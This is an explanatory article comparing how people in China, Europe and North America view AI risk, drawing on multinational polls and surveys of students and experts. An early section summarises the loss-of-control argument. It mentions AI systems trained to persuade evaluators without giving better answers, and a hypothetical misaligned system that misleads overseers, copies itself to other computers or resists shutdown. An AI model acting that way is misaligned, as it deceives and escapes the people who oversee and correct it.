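# How attitudes to AI safety and extinction risk differ between China, Europe and North America

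## What is being compared, and how surveys measure it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because the systems escape human control. The most extreme of these harms is human extinction. Pollsters and academics in many countries now ask people how likely they think such harms are, how much they worry about them and whom they would trust to prevent them. They mostly survey the public, and sometimes AI researchers. Officials seldom answer surveys, so evidence of their views has to come from speeches, standards and laws.

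China, Europe and North America are awkward to compare because China is one state, Europe is several dozen, and "North America" in survey work mostly means the United States, and less often Canada. Researchers can also be sorted by where they work or by where they studied, so a Beijing graduate with a job in Toronto could be counted under North America or China.

### Why some researchers fear extinction and others do not

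The fear starts from how developers build AI systems. They train a modern system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and that measure can differ from what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two small cases. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct but did not improve the answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call such systems misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers intended.

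A misaligned system much more capable than its overseers might mislead them, copy itself to other computers or resist shutdown, since it couldn't achieve its goal once switched off. Human survival would then depend on goals that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues argue that this could happen only if the system had the necessary abilities, tended to use them against human control, and was deployed with enough access to do damage. Part of the disagreement among experts comes from multiplying different probabilities for these three conditions. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, gets a one in eight chance of losing control, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets one in a thousand.

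Sceptics dispute particular steps in this chain. Some think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, calls talk of extinction baseless speculation and says it distracts from more urgent harms that are already happening. Someone could agree about the distraction and still think extinction is possible.

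In the early days of computing, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised worries about machines escaping control. The fear was already spreading among the public by 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW, says the organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion, because they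 thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement doesn't specify how likely extinction is, when it might happen or what would cause it, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign.

### Extinction risk and loss of control

Extinction risk, strictly defined, is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Survey writers often define it more broadly. AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, has asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. That wording groups respondents who expect people to survive with no say over their future with those who expect everyone to die. Percentages from this question therefore measure something different from percentages from a question about extinction alone.

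Assumptions built into survey questions also affect the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an AI Impacts survey, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist. Suppose a researcher thinks such machines have a 50% chance of arriving and would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe if they did. The researcher would answer 20% if the question assumes the machines will arrive, but 10% if it doesn't, provided nothing else could cause the catastrophe. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied to critics that it is still worth finding out, in at least one survey, whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern. That seems right, as long as readers check what respondents were told to assume.

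Loss of control is a wider idea, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions share this basic idea but differ in detail. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be permanent. Chinese standards officials have framed the issue in terms of authority. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, cite a principle from a 2025 government-backed framework that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority".

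Looser definitions of "loss of control" cover a wide range of events. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers the term "poorly defined to date", and on a literal reading it includes even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails. Extinction is at the extreme end of this range, but it could also happen without any loss of control if people deliberately used an obedient AI system to build a weapon. An official who warns about losing control of AI is therefore not necessarily warning about extinction.

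### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation remains a difficulty even when terms are defined. English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns enemies. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that the Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both, and only context shows which one a speaker means.

In September 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued 人工智能安全治理框架, literally "artificial intelligence *anquan* governance framework". The English text is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but Xinhua, the state news agency, used "security" in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), as did Mark (2024), a lawyer writing for foreign clients, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Both translations are correct, since *anquan* can mean either. But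 English readers will probably expect a document about malfunctions and runaway systems if the title says "safety", and one about hackers and spies if it says "security".

Anquan means both safety and security, and its security sense covers more in China than in most Western discussions of AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard on AI anquan that lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. In an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan said that Communist Party texts on AI had mostly used the word to mean ideological and political stability, but that newer ones also used it for catastrophic risks.

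A survey respondent in Chengdu asked about AI anquan may think of fraud, stolen data, public order or a machine that nobody can switch off, and the pollster will not know which. Naming the outcome in the question is safer. Chinese has a separate term for existential risk, 生存风险, which Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for when they collected statements by Chinese experts in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*.

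### Probability, worry and priority

Even in one language, "How dangerous do people think AI is?" can mean several different questions. A bookkeeper in Lyon, for example, might give extinction from AI a 10% chance when a pollster asks for a number. Asked how much this troubles her from day to day, she might answer "not much", since she can do nothing about it. Asked to rank a list of harms, she might put job loss first, because she expects software to do her work within five years.

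Her answers are consistent with each other, but three newspapers could accurately report them in different ways. One could report the probability she gives, a one-in-ten chance of AI ending humanity. Another could report her level of worry, which is low, and a third could report her priorities, since she cares more about jobs.

The opposite pattern, a low probability with a high priority, occurs among real people. Wasil and Durgin quote US Representative Don Beyer, who argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI ending humanity is too much to ignore. So people in a country where extinction is thought more likely may not necessarily want their government to deal with it first.

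Each kind of question has its own problem. Rankings depend on the options listed. If job loss is left off, a respondent who would have ranked it first has to choose something else, though her opinions have not changed. Probability estimates depend on how the analyst averages them. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth answers 91%, the mean is 10% but the median, the middle answer, is 1%. Researchers have asked less about worry. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies and found that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, while 4% concerned feelings and 7% behaviour.

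### Who answers, and how far the numbers reach

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. A pollster might draw addresses at random from a national register and interview one adult at each. Because selection is random, the pollster can estimate the likely size of the sampling error.

Suppose 50% of 1,000 randomly selected adults call AI dangerous. The standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.0158. Multiplying this by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster drew many such samples, the range within 3.1 points of each result would contain the true figure about 95% of the time. The margin hardly depends on the size of the country, so a sample of 1,000 people is about as precise for China as for Ireland. To halve the margin, the pollster needs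 four times as many people.

The margin of error grows when analysts split a sample into subgroups or compare two samples. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gives the example of a subgroup of 160 respondents, where the margin is about 8 points. For the gap between two countries with 1,000 respondents each, the errors of both samples combine, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.00025 + 0.00025), or 4.4 points. A three-point difference between Germany and France in such a survey could easily be due to sampling error.

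Most polls on AI do not use probability samples. Dreksler and colleagues found them in only 18% of the 112 studies they could classify. The most common substitute is the online panel, made up of volunteers who have signed up to answer surveys online. Pollsters often set quotas for age, sex and region, or weight the answers afterwards, so that the respondents resemble the population in those respects. They cannot correct for traits they do not measure, and they rarely set quotas for ease with technology, which plausibly affects opinions about AI. People without internet access cannot join these panels, as the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF, 2024) points out. In middle-income countries such as China, panels are usually more urban and better educated than the population.

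To compare the accuracy of volunteer and probability-based samples, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in the summer of 2021. It drew them from three probability-based panels and three suppliers of volunteers, and checked the results against high-quality government data on matters such as voting and health. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) reports that the average error was twice as large in the volunteer samples. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) calls a margin of sampling error for volunteer samples "misleading", in guidance that Langer (2026) quotes. Some pollsters instead print a "credibility interval", which looks the same but, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), relies on assumptions that may be difficult to validate. Readers can interpret "plus or minus 3 points"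 beside an online poll as the error that would remain if the volunteers had been drawn at random.

A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach, such as the students in one lecture hall. It can show that an opinion exists and suggest what correlates with it, but it cannot represent a country's population. Surveys of experts have a related problem, because researchers may invite nearly everyone in a field and hear back from only some. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who ignored her invitation from AI Impacts, guessed that junior people and those keen to make their voices heard were more likely to reply. No sampling method helps with self-censorship, where respondents give the answer that seems safe.

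### What "culture" can mean

When people in two countries answer a survey question differently, commentators often attribute the difference to culture. They may mean values, such as how much weight people give to privacy against public order, or institutions, such as whether people expect courts and regulators to restrain companies. They may also mean economic experience, such as whether new machines arrived with rising wages or with factory closures, or the media, from films about robots to what editors choose, or are free, to print.

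Suppose 70% of people in one country and 40% in another expect AI to improve their lives. With 1,000 randomly selected respondents in each country, the 30-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. But any of the four explanations, alone or in combination, could produce it. Interviewing ten times as many people would not show which ones are responsible, because the comparison would still be between two countries that differ in many ways.

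To separate the explanations, a researcher needs cases where one possible cause differs while another stays the same. Within one country, all families live under the same courts, but only some have grown richer. Emigrants may keep their values but read different newspapers. Researchers can also ask a population the same question before and after news coverage changes. Such evidence is scarce. Dreksler and colleagues found that much of the polling on AI is descriptive and that few surveys repeat the same questions over the years.

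## General attitudes to AI in 32 countries: the Ipsos survey of 2026

The French polling company Ipsos runs one of the few surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions about AI year after year. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 23,532 adults under 75 online in 32 countries, an average of about 735 per country, between 20 March and 3 April 2026. Respondents said how far they agreed with short statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence". This table gives the percentages who agreed that such products make them excited, that they make them nervous, and that they have more benefits than drawbacks.

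| Country | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 40 | 85 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | 38 |
| Canada | 26 | 67 | 34 |
| Britain | 29 | 62 | 38 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | 37 |
| France | 33 | 49 | 38 |
| Poland | 44 | 37 | 47 |

Chinese respondents are far more positive than those in the other countries compared here, both in their excitement about AI and in their view of its benefits. Poland, which ranks second, is 39 points lower on excitement and 38 points lower on benefits.

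The Chinese figures do not represent all of China, though. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reported the survey's first round, listed mainland China among twelve countries where online samples tend to be more urban, educated or richer than the population. None of the six Western countries in the table was on that list. So the table compares mostly urban Chinese internet users with samples closer to a cross-section of Germans or Americans.

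The same report allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Averaged across countries, 59% of highly educated respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, against 45% of those with little education. In the most extreme case, every Chinese respondent was highly educated, nobody else in China was, and the same 14-point gap held there. Correcting for this would lower the Chinese figure for 2026 from 85% to 71%, which is still 33 points above the American one. The correction ignores other differences between people in farming villages and members of an online panel, such as how often they use AI, but these would have to be very large to close the gap between China and the United States. Nervousness hardly varied with education (40% and 41%).

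### Calm without enthusiasm

Germany and Poland don't fit a division between an optimistic East and a fearful West, although China, the United States, Canada and Britain do. Germans (41%) and Poles (37%) are about as likely as the Chinese (40%) to say that AI products make them nervous, but they are less excited. Even two random samples of 735 people could easily differ by up to five points by chance, so these three percentages are best read as equal.

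Germans are also about as likely as Americans to see more good than harm in AI products (37% and 38%), but they are 23 points less likely to say AI makes them nervous. Nervousness alone therefore can't explain the low German figure.

People can be both excited and nervous about AI, and a fair number in continental Europe report neither feeling. In China the shares who agreed that AI makes them excited and nervous add up to 123%, so at least 23% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly level worldwide and that often the same people feel both. In Germany the two shares add up to only 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither statement. The same calculation gives at least 19% in Poland and 18% in France, but only 3% in the United States. All these figures are minimums, and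 the true shares could be much higher.

Attitudes vary at least as much within Asia as within the West. In India 79% were excited and 63% nervous, and in Thailand the figures were 77% and 61%. Indians are about as excited as the Chinese and about as nervous as the Americans. In the previous year's survey, Ipsos (2025) found that only 29% of Japanese respondents were nervous, the lowest share of 30 countries, but only 46% were excited, almost the same share as in Germany that year.

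The clearest division within the West is between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. In 2025, Ipsos described the United States, Britain, Canada, Ireland and Australia as much more nervous than excited about AI, and European countries as less nervous but only moderately excited. Ireland is in the European Union and has the same AI law as Germany, yet 64% of Irish respondents were nervous in 2025, the same share as in the United States and 18 points more than in Germany. In *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a commentary on the 2026 results, Ipsos also writes that the pessimism "isn't uniquely American".

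Attitudes differ considerably among the continental countries. In 2025, 55% of Swedes were nervous and 34% excited, closer to the British (61% and 37%) than to the Poles (40% and 49%). Belgians were even less excited than Swedes. Anyone who quotes a "European" figure should therefore say which countries it covers.

People in China are excited about AI, but most do not seem to trust it unconditionally. In the survey, 79% of Chinese respondents said they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in any of the Asia-Pacific markets that Ipsos compared. In Australia, where people are far more nervous about AI, the share was 52%. Part of that difference may come from the second half of the statement, since people who don't use AI tools are unlikely to say that they use them anyway.

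### Before and after ChatGPT

Ipsos held the first round of interviews in November and December 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another round each year from 2023 to 2026. This table shows the percentage of respondents who said that AI products make them nervous. Ipsos did not include China in 2023 and left it out of its published report for 2025.

| Country | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
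|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 | – | 34 | – | 40 |
| United States | 52 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Canada | 49 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 67 |
| Britain | 50 | 65 | 64 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany | 37 | 46 | 44 | 46 | 41 |
| France | 32 | 52 | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| Poland | 30 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 37 |

Between 2021 and 2023, nervousness rose in every country that took part in both rounds, by 12 points on average (Ipsos, 2024). Among the countries in the table, it rose most in France, by 20 points, and least in Poland, by eight. Ipsos attributes the rise to ChatGPT, but it had only two measurements, about 18 months apart, and the period also brought extensive news coverage and public warnings from AI researchers. People who had tried a chatbot and people who had only read about one may have become nervous for different reasons, and the averages combine both groups.

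The split between the Anglosphere and the rest is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 about half of Americans, Canadians and Britons were already nervous about AI, while the French and the Poles gave nearly the same answers as the Chinese. The spread of chatbots since then therefore cannot fully explain why Americans are nervous. It might better explain French attitudes, since most of the gap between French and Chinese respondents opened up after 2021.

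In 2024 Ipsos was unsure whether nervousness about AI had peaked, as people got used to it, or had only reached a plateau and would rise again once AI reached schools and workplaces. A plateau now seems to describe the United States better, since the share of people who are nervous has stayed at 63% or 64% since 2023. In Germany and Poland the share has fallen slightly since 2025. In China it has risen from 30% to 40% over the whole period, nearly as large a rise as in the United States. Only six points of China's rise came after 2024, which is close to what chance could produce, and with two survey rounds missing it is hard to say when the rest came.

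From 2025 to 2026, the share of respondents excited about AI fell by eight points in Britain and Germany, seven in France, and five in the United States, Canada and Poland. Sampling error could explain a five-point fall in one country, but it is less likely to explain falls in all six. Some change in how Ipsos recruits respondents could also have lowered all six figures. In China, the share rose from 80% in 2024 to 83% in 2026. The gap in excitement between China and the West has therefore been growing, mainly because excitement has fallen in the West, while the gap in nervousness between China and the United States shrank from 30 points in 2024 to 24 in 2026.

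Ipsos says that attitudes have changed little since 2023. This is fairly accurate for nervousness but less so for excitement in these six countries.

Opinions about the benefits of AI show the risk of inferring a trend from two dates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data by a Stanford University institute, noted that the share of Germans who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 37% in the first round to 49% in 2025. In 2026 it was back at 37%. According to figures that Ipsos gave to Stanford HAI but may not have published itself, the Chinese share had risen nine points by 2025. That would put it at 87%, compared with 85% in 2026. China's share has been high in every round with data, so this finding is much more reliable than the German rise.

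### The same gap with other questions

A separate survey with a different question also found a wide gap between China and the United States, which suggests that the gap is unlikely to be a product of Ipsos's wording or panels. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

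The American figure is within a few points of Ipsos's, but the Chinese figure is 16 points lower, and the gap between the two countries narrows from 47 points to 34. "Risks" may sound more serious than "drawbacks", and Chinese respondents may be more willing to acknowledge risks. A tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers could also inflate Ipsos's Chinese figures for excitement and benefits. It cannot fully explain them, because it would also lead people to agree that AI makes them nervous, and most Chinese respondents do not.

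The Melbourne survey also ran online, so it has the same weakness, but Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remain after they allow for age and education. More than 80% of the Chinese employees in the survey said they regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. Yet Stanford HAI points out that, in data on whole populations, AI use rises with national income. One possible explanation is that online panels in poorer countries attract people who already use AI and like it, which would be harder to correct for than age or education.

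Mandate, a polling company, asked nearly 14,000 people in nine countries more bluntly whether AI's effects on society are already negative, according to a commentary in Social Europe. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said yes, compared with 35% across the seven continental European countries. Although the question was different, the results are consistent with the Ipsos finding that attitudes do not divide simply between East and West.

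Mandate's results may also help explain the calm of continental Europe. When asked about AI's merits, 45% of Hungarians and Italians, 44% of the French, 43% of Poles and 41% of Germans gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Social Europe concludes that the contrast is between publics that have formed a view and publics that have not. The Ipsos figures support this reading, since at least a fifth of German respondents said they were neither excited nor nervous. However, some people who gave a neutral answer may have thought hard about AI and decided that the good and the bad are about equal.

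Never having tried AI does not seem to explain the Anglosphere's pessimism. Only 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans in Mandate's poll use a chatbot every week, against 65% of Spaniards, but British and American media discuss AI constantly. Political divisions also vary by country. Up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain call AI harmful, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly give positive or neutral answers. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries. Ipsos found a similar gap in 2021, when 55% of men and 49% of women across its 28 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks.

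The share of Americans who call AI harmful depends partly on how easily a poll lets them answer "mixed". In its commentary on American opinion, Ipsos reports that 35% of Americans think AI's impact on society today is negative and 10% think it is positive, while most call it mixed. Mandate's figure for negative effects was 50%. Both polls find more American critics than enthusiasts.

### Young people and the "dangers" of AI

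GlobeScan, a research consultancy, surveyed 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. It asked respondents how serious they considered each of a list of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published in May 2026, covers only Generation Z, roughly those born since the late 1990s. This table shows the share of Generation Z respondents who chose "very serious".

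| Market | "Very serious" (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 40 |
| Poland | 31 |
| Britain | 30 |
| Canada | 27 |
| Germany | 24 |
| France | 18 |
| China | 13 |

Young Americans and young Chinese are again far apart when asked how serious AI's dangers are, rather than how they feel about AI products. Young people in continental Europe are again mostly less likely than young Americans to be worried. Some countries rank differently than they do in the Ipsos survey, however. In that survey, Canadians are the most nervous of the seven and Poles the least, but here young Canadians rank fourth and young Poles second. Only 12% of young Thais call AI's dangers very serious, though 61% of Thais told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous.

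Age and small sample sizes could each explain some of this. GlobeScan's full samples average about 970 people per market. If a fifth of those people belong to Generation Z, each percentage in the table is based on fewer than 200 answers. The seven-point difference between Poland and Germany could then be chance, but the 27-point difference between the United States and China is too large to be.

The wording probably matters too, because people can consider AI a very serious global problem without feeling nervous about it in their own lives. A young Pole may feel no unease when using a chatbot and still think that AI threatens elections or jobs elsewhere. GlobeScan did not say which dangers it meant, so respondents could have been thinking of fraud, unemployment, killer robots or anything else.

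### Nervous about what?

None of these surveys asked whether AI might kill everyone or escape human control. The Ipsos statements are about products and services. Gillespie and colleagues asked people to weigh benefits against risks without naming a risk, and Mandate asked about effects that have already happened, which rules out extinction. In explaining why Americans are so negative, Ipsos writes that many see AI as a risk to "humanity as a whole". Answers about nervousness cannot show how many, because people who fear for their jobs would give the same answer as people who fear for the species.

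An older Ipsos question was closer to the subject of AI safety, and countries ranked differently on it. In its survey of predictions for 2023, Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. On average 27% thought so, and the share was significantly higher in India, Indonesia and China (World Economic Forum, 2023). Chinese respondents, who are among the least nervous about AI products, were therefore among the more likely to expect problems from a rogue program.

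"Problems" are much less serious than extinction, and a prediction about a single year is little evidence of what people expect by 2050. Still, the result weakens any inference from Chinese respondents' low nervousness to a belief that AI is safe. The tilt of online samples towards urban and educated people can't easily explain the result, since Ipsos's Chinese samples had the same tilt when they gave positive answers about AI. Someone in Shanghai who loves her translation app but thinks a runaway system quite likely would count as excited in the 2026 survey, which would not record her view of that risk.

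## Asking directly about extinction: students in Beijing and publics in the West

Public survey data from China on AI are scarce, especially on whether it could wipe out humanity. In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked students that question at Peking University and Tsinghua University in Beijing, the country's two most prestigious universities. In *Survey* (2024), they compare the answers with American polls, from which they borrowed many of their questions. They conclude that the students worry less about an existential threat from AI than people in the United States and Europe do, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the students expect more good from AI.

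### How the students answered

Each university has an online forum called Treehole (树洞) that only its current students can use. Corvino and Li ran the survey there from 18 to 20 April and received 1,028 valid responses, 518 from Peking and 510 from Tsinghua. They paid each respondent a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. Collecting WeChat IDs let them exclude bots and people who tried to answer twice. But students may not have felt anonymous after giving their IDs, even if nobody connected the IDs with their answers.

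The respondents were a convenience sample of forum users who chose to answer questions about AI for a small payment. About 60% were men. Neither university publishes its sex ratio, so Corvino and Li estimated it from sources such as departmental announcements and blog posts. They got roughly the same figure and left the answers unweighted. They warn that the results cannot be extended to the rest of China.

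Most of the American figures come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 US adults online in April 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. Its poll partly repeated a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans from shortly before, and the table includes some of YouGov's results.

| Subject | Students, April 2024 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7% disagree | 48% expect more good, 31% more harm (Rethink Priorities) |
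| Worry about AI in daily life | 31% worried, 49% not very or not at all | 28% worry at least a fair amount, 72% little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% call extinction from AI very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| AI will become more intelligent than humans | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% call it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
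| Pausing AI development | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities); 58–61% for, 19–23% against (YouGov) |
| Government regulation | 85% for, 6% against | 70% for, 21% against (Rethink Priorities) |

Readers of the article should rely on its main text, because the summary at the top gives support for regulation as 31%, while the main text gives 85.3%.

The difference in optimism is large, though its size depends on which American poll is used. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 46% expected equal amounts of both. Rethink Priorities notes that Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities' own poll, which offered a finer range of answers, put optimism at 48%, still 32 points below the students'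 80%.

The difference is much less clear on regulation. In a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022, 82% of Americans supported government regulation of AI, almost the same share as the students. The lower American figures come from questions about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The Chinese students were asked to agree only with the weaker claim that the government should regulate AI.

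It is more unusual that so many students were optimistic and also wanted regulation. At least 65% must have held both views, since 80% expected more good than harm and 85% wanted regulation. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose regulation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The figures on extinction, 17% against 44%, come from questions that measure different things. The students' question, as printed, begins "How worried are you" and asks about machines that "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". But Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement, and compare them with answers to YouGov's question about how likely extinction is. A student who gave AI a 10% chance of ending humanity might disagree that it poses a threat, while an American with the same estimate might call extinction "somewhat likely".

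YouGov also asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That sounds closer to the students' question, but Rethink Priorities argues that respondents could have taken "concerned" to refer to how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt.

Rethink Priorities therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately and gave the likelihood question a time limit. Only 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The students could thus appear 27 points less fearful than Americans when compared with YouGov's figure, five points less fearful when compared with the 50-year figure, or eight points more fearful when compared with the ten-year figure. YouGov's figure is the fairest comparison in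 one respect, because neither YouGov nor Corvino and Li set a time limit.

Some real difference probably remains. Even if all the neutral or uncertain students had agreed that AI could threaten the human race, the total would have been 36%, still below YouGov's 44%. Rethink Priorities found that younger Americans were more inclined than older ones to think extinction from AI possible, so a poll of American students might well have produced a higher figure.

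Timing may have exaggerated the difference. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The American polls followed within weeks, while the letter was still in the news, but the Chinese students answered their survey a year later.

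People might also hide a belief in extinction because it sounds foolish. To test for this, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. That could mean some respondents played down their own fears, or that they overestimated other people's. The technique might be even more useful in China, where respondents have other reasons to be careful.

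Both the students and Americans think other dangers are more likely than AI to end humanity. Corvino and Li asked the students to rank possible causes of extinction, and misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose a single cause, 4% chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific causes listed, and 42% chose nuclear war.

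Existential risk ranked much higher when the students compared only the risks of AI, by how much each one concerned them. More students put it first than any other risk except surveillance and loss of privacy, which 27% put first. The two rankings are compatible because the earlier one measures probability and this one measures concern.

Daily worry hardly differed either, at 31% of the students and 28% of Americans. More Americans than students worried little (72% against 49%), largely because a fifth of the students gave a neutral or uncertain answer, a category missing from the American results. Rethink Priorities also found that worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do general harm than with expecting extinction, perhaps because people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of the species.

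### A Chinese sample in which most saw an existential risk

In an earlier survey of Chinese respondents, 68% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, about four times the share of Beijing students who saw a threat (Zeng and Sun, 2023, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*). Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid questionnaires between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

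The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research organisation, ran the survey with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The center's founder, Zeng Yi, a professor at the academy, is one of the Chinese scientists most outspoken about extinction. He raised it in a briefing to the UN Security Council, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. The researchers published the questionnaire online and shared it through WeChat, including among groups of friends. People in their circles may have been unusually familiar with worries about extinction.

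AI scholars and developers made up 29% of participants, but they were less likely than people outside AI to see an existential risk, so they do not seem to explain the high overall figure of 68%. Among the 63 participants with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, 72% saw such a risk, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a group.

Wording probably explains more. Zeng and Sun defined strong AI as human-level AI together with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. Their participants had to imagine that such a system existed before judging whether it was dangerous. Corvino and Li asked about machines with AI in general, and only half of their students expected AI ever to become more intelligent than humans. Even if all the students who saw a threat belonged to that half, they would make up only 35% of it, so assuming that strong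 AI exists can explain at most part of the difference. "Risk" is also a weaker word than "threat", and someone who considers a catastrophe very improbable can still agree that a risk exists.

In the same survey, 77% said that strong AI should be developed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% regarded it as an existential risk and still wanted it developed. When participants described risks and benefits in their own words, the risk they mentioned most was that people would be unable to control strong AI, and the benefit they mentioned most was higher productivity. Many may have felt that there was time to solve the control problem, since the most common prediction for strong AI's arrival was 2050.

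Averaging these two convenience samples, or picking the one that fits a theory, would be wrong. Their results, 17% and 68%, are further apart than those of the students and the Americans in YouGov's poll. Any claim that Chinese people do not fear extinction from AI therefore depends on which question was asked and who answered it.

### Western publics in 2026

Western figures are far more recent. From 13 to 15 September 2026, the British polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for the news organisation Politico, asking how great a risk there is that AI will destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), an American news report, gives the results for the United States, where 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%.

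The other countries were Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, 55% to 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, and 22% to 33% thought the risk was very low or nonexistent. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same poll, puts the first figure close to two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada, so the lower figures are for Spain and Germany.

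The French result is surprising because French and American answers about the destruction of humanity hardly differ, whereas in the Ipsos survey from the spring the French were clearly less nervous than Americans about AI products. However, the mood in France may have changed between the two surveys.

Americans stood out in how many thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, at 17%. Irtafax reports an average of 12% across the six countries, which implies about 11% for the other five if each country counts equally.

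Public First asked these questions just after current and former employees of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had warned that AI could kill everyone and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly supported slowing development. Some respondents may have been repeating what they had heard in the news, and the poll cannot show whether they will hold the same views in a year.

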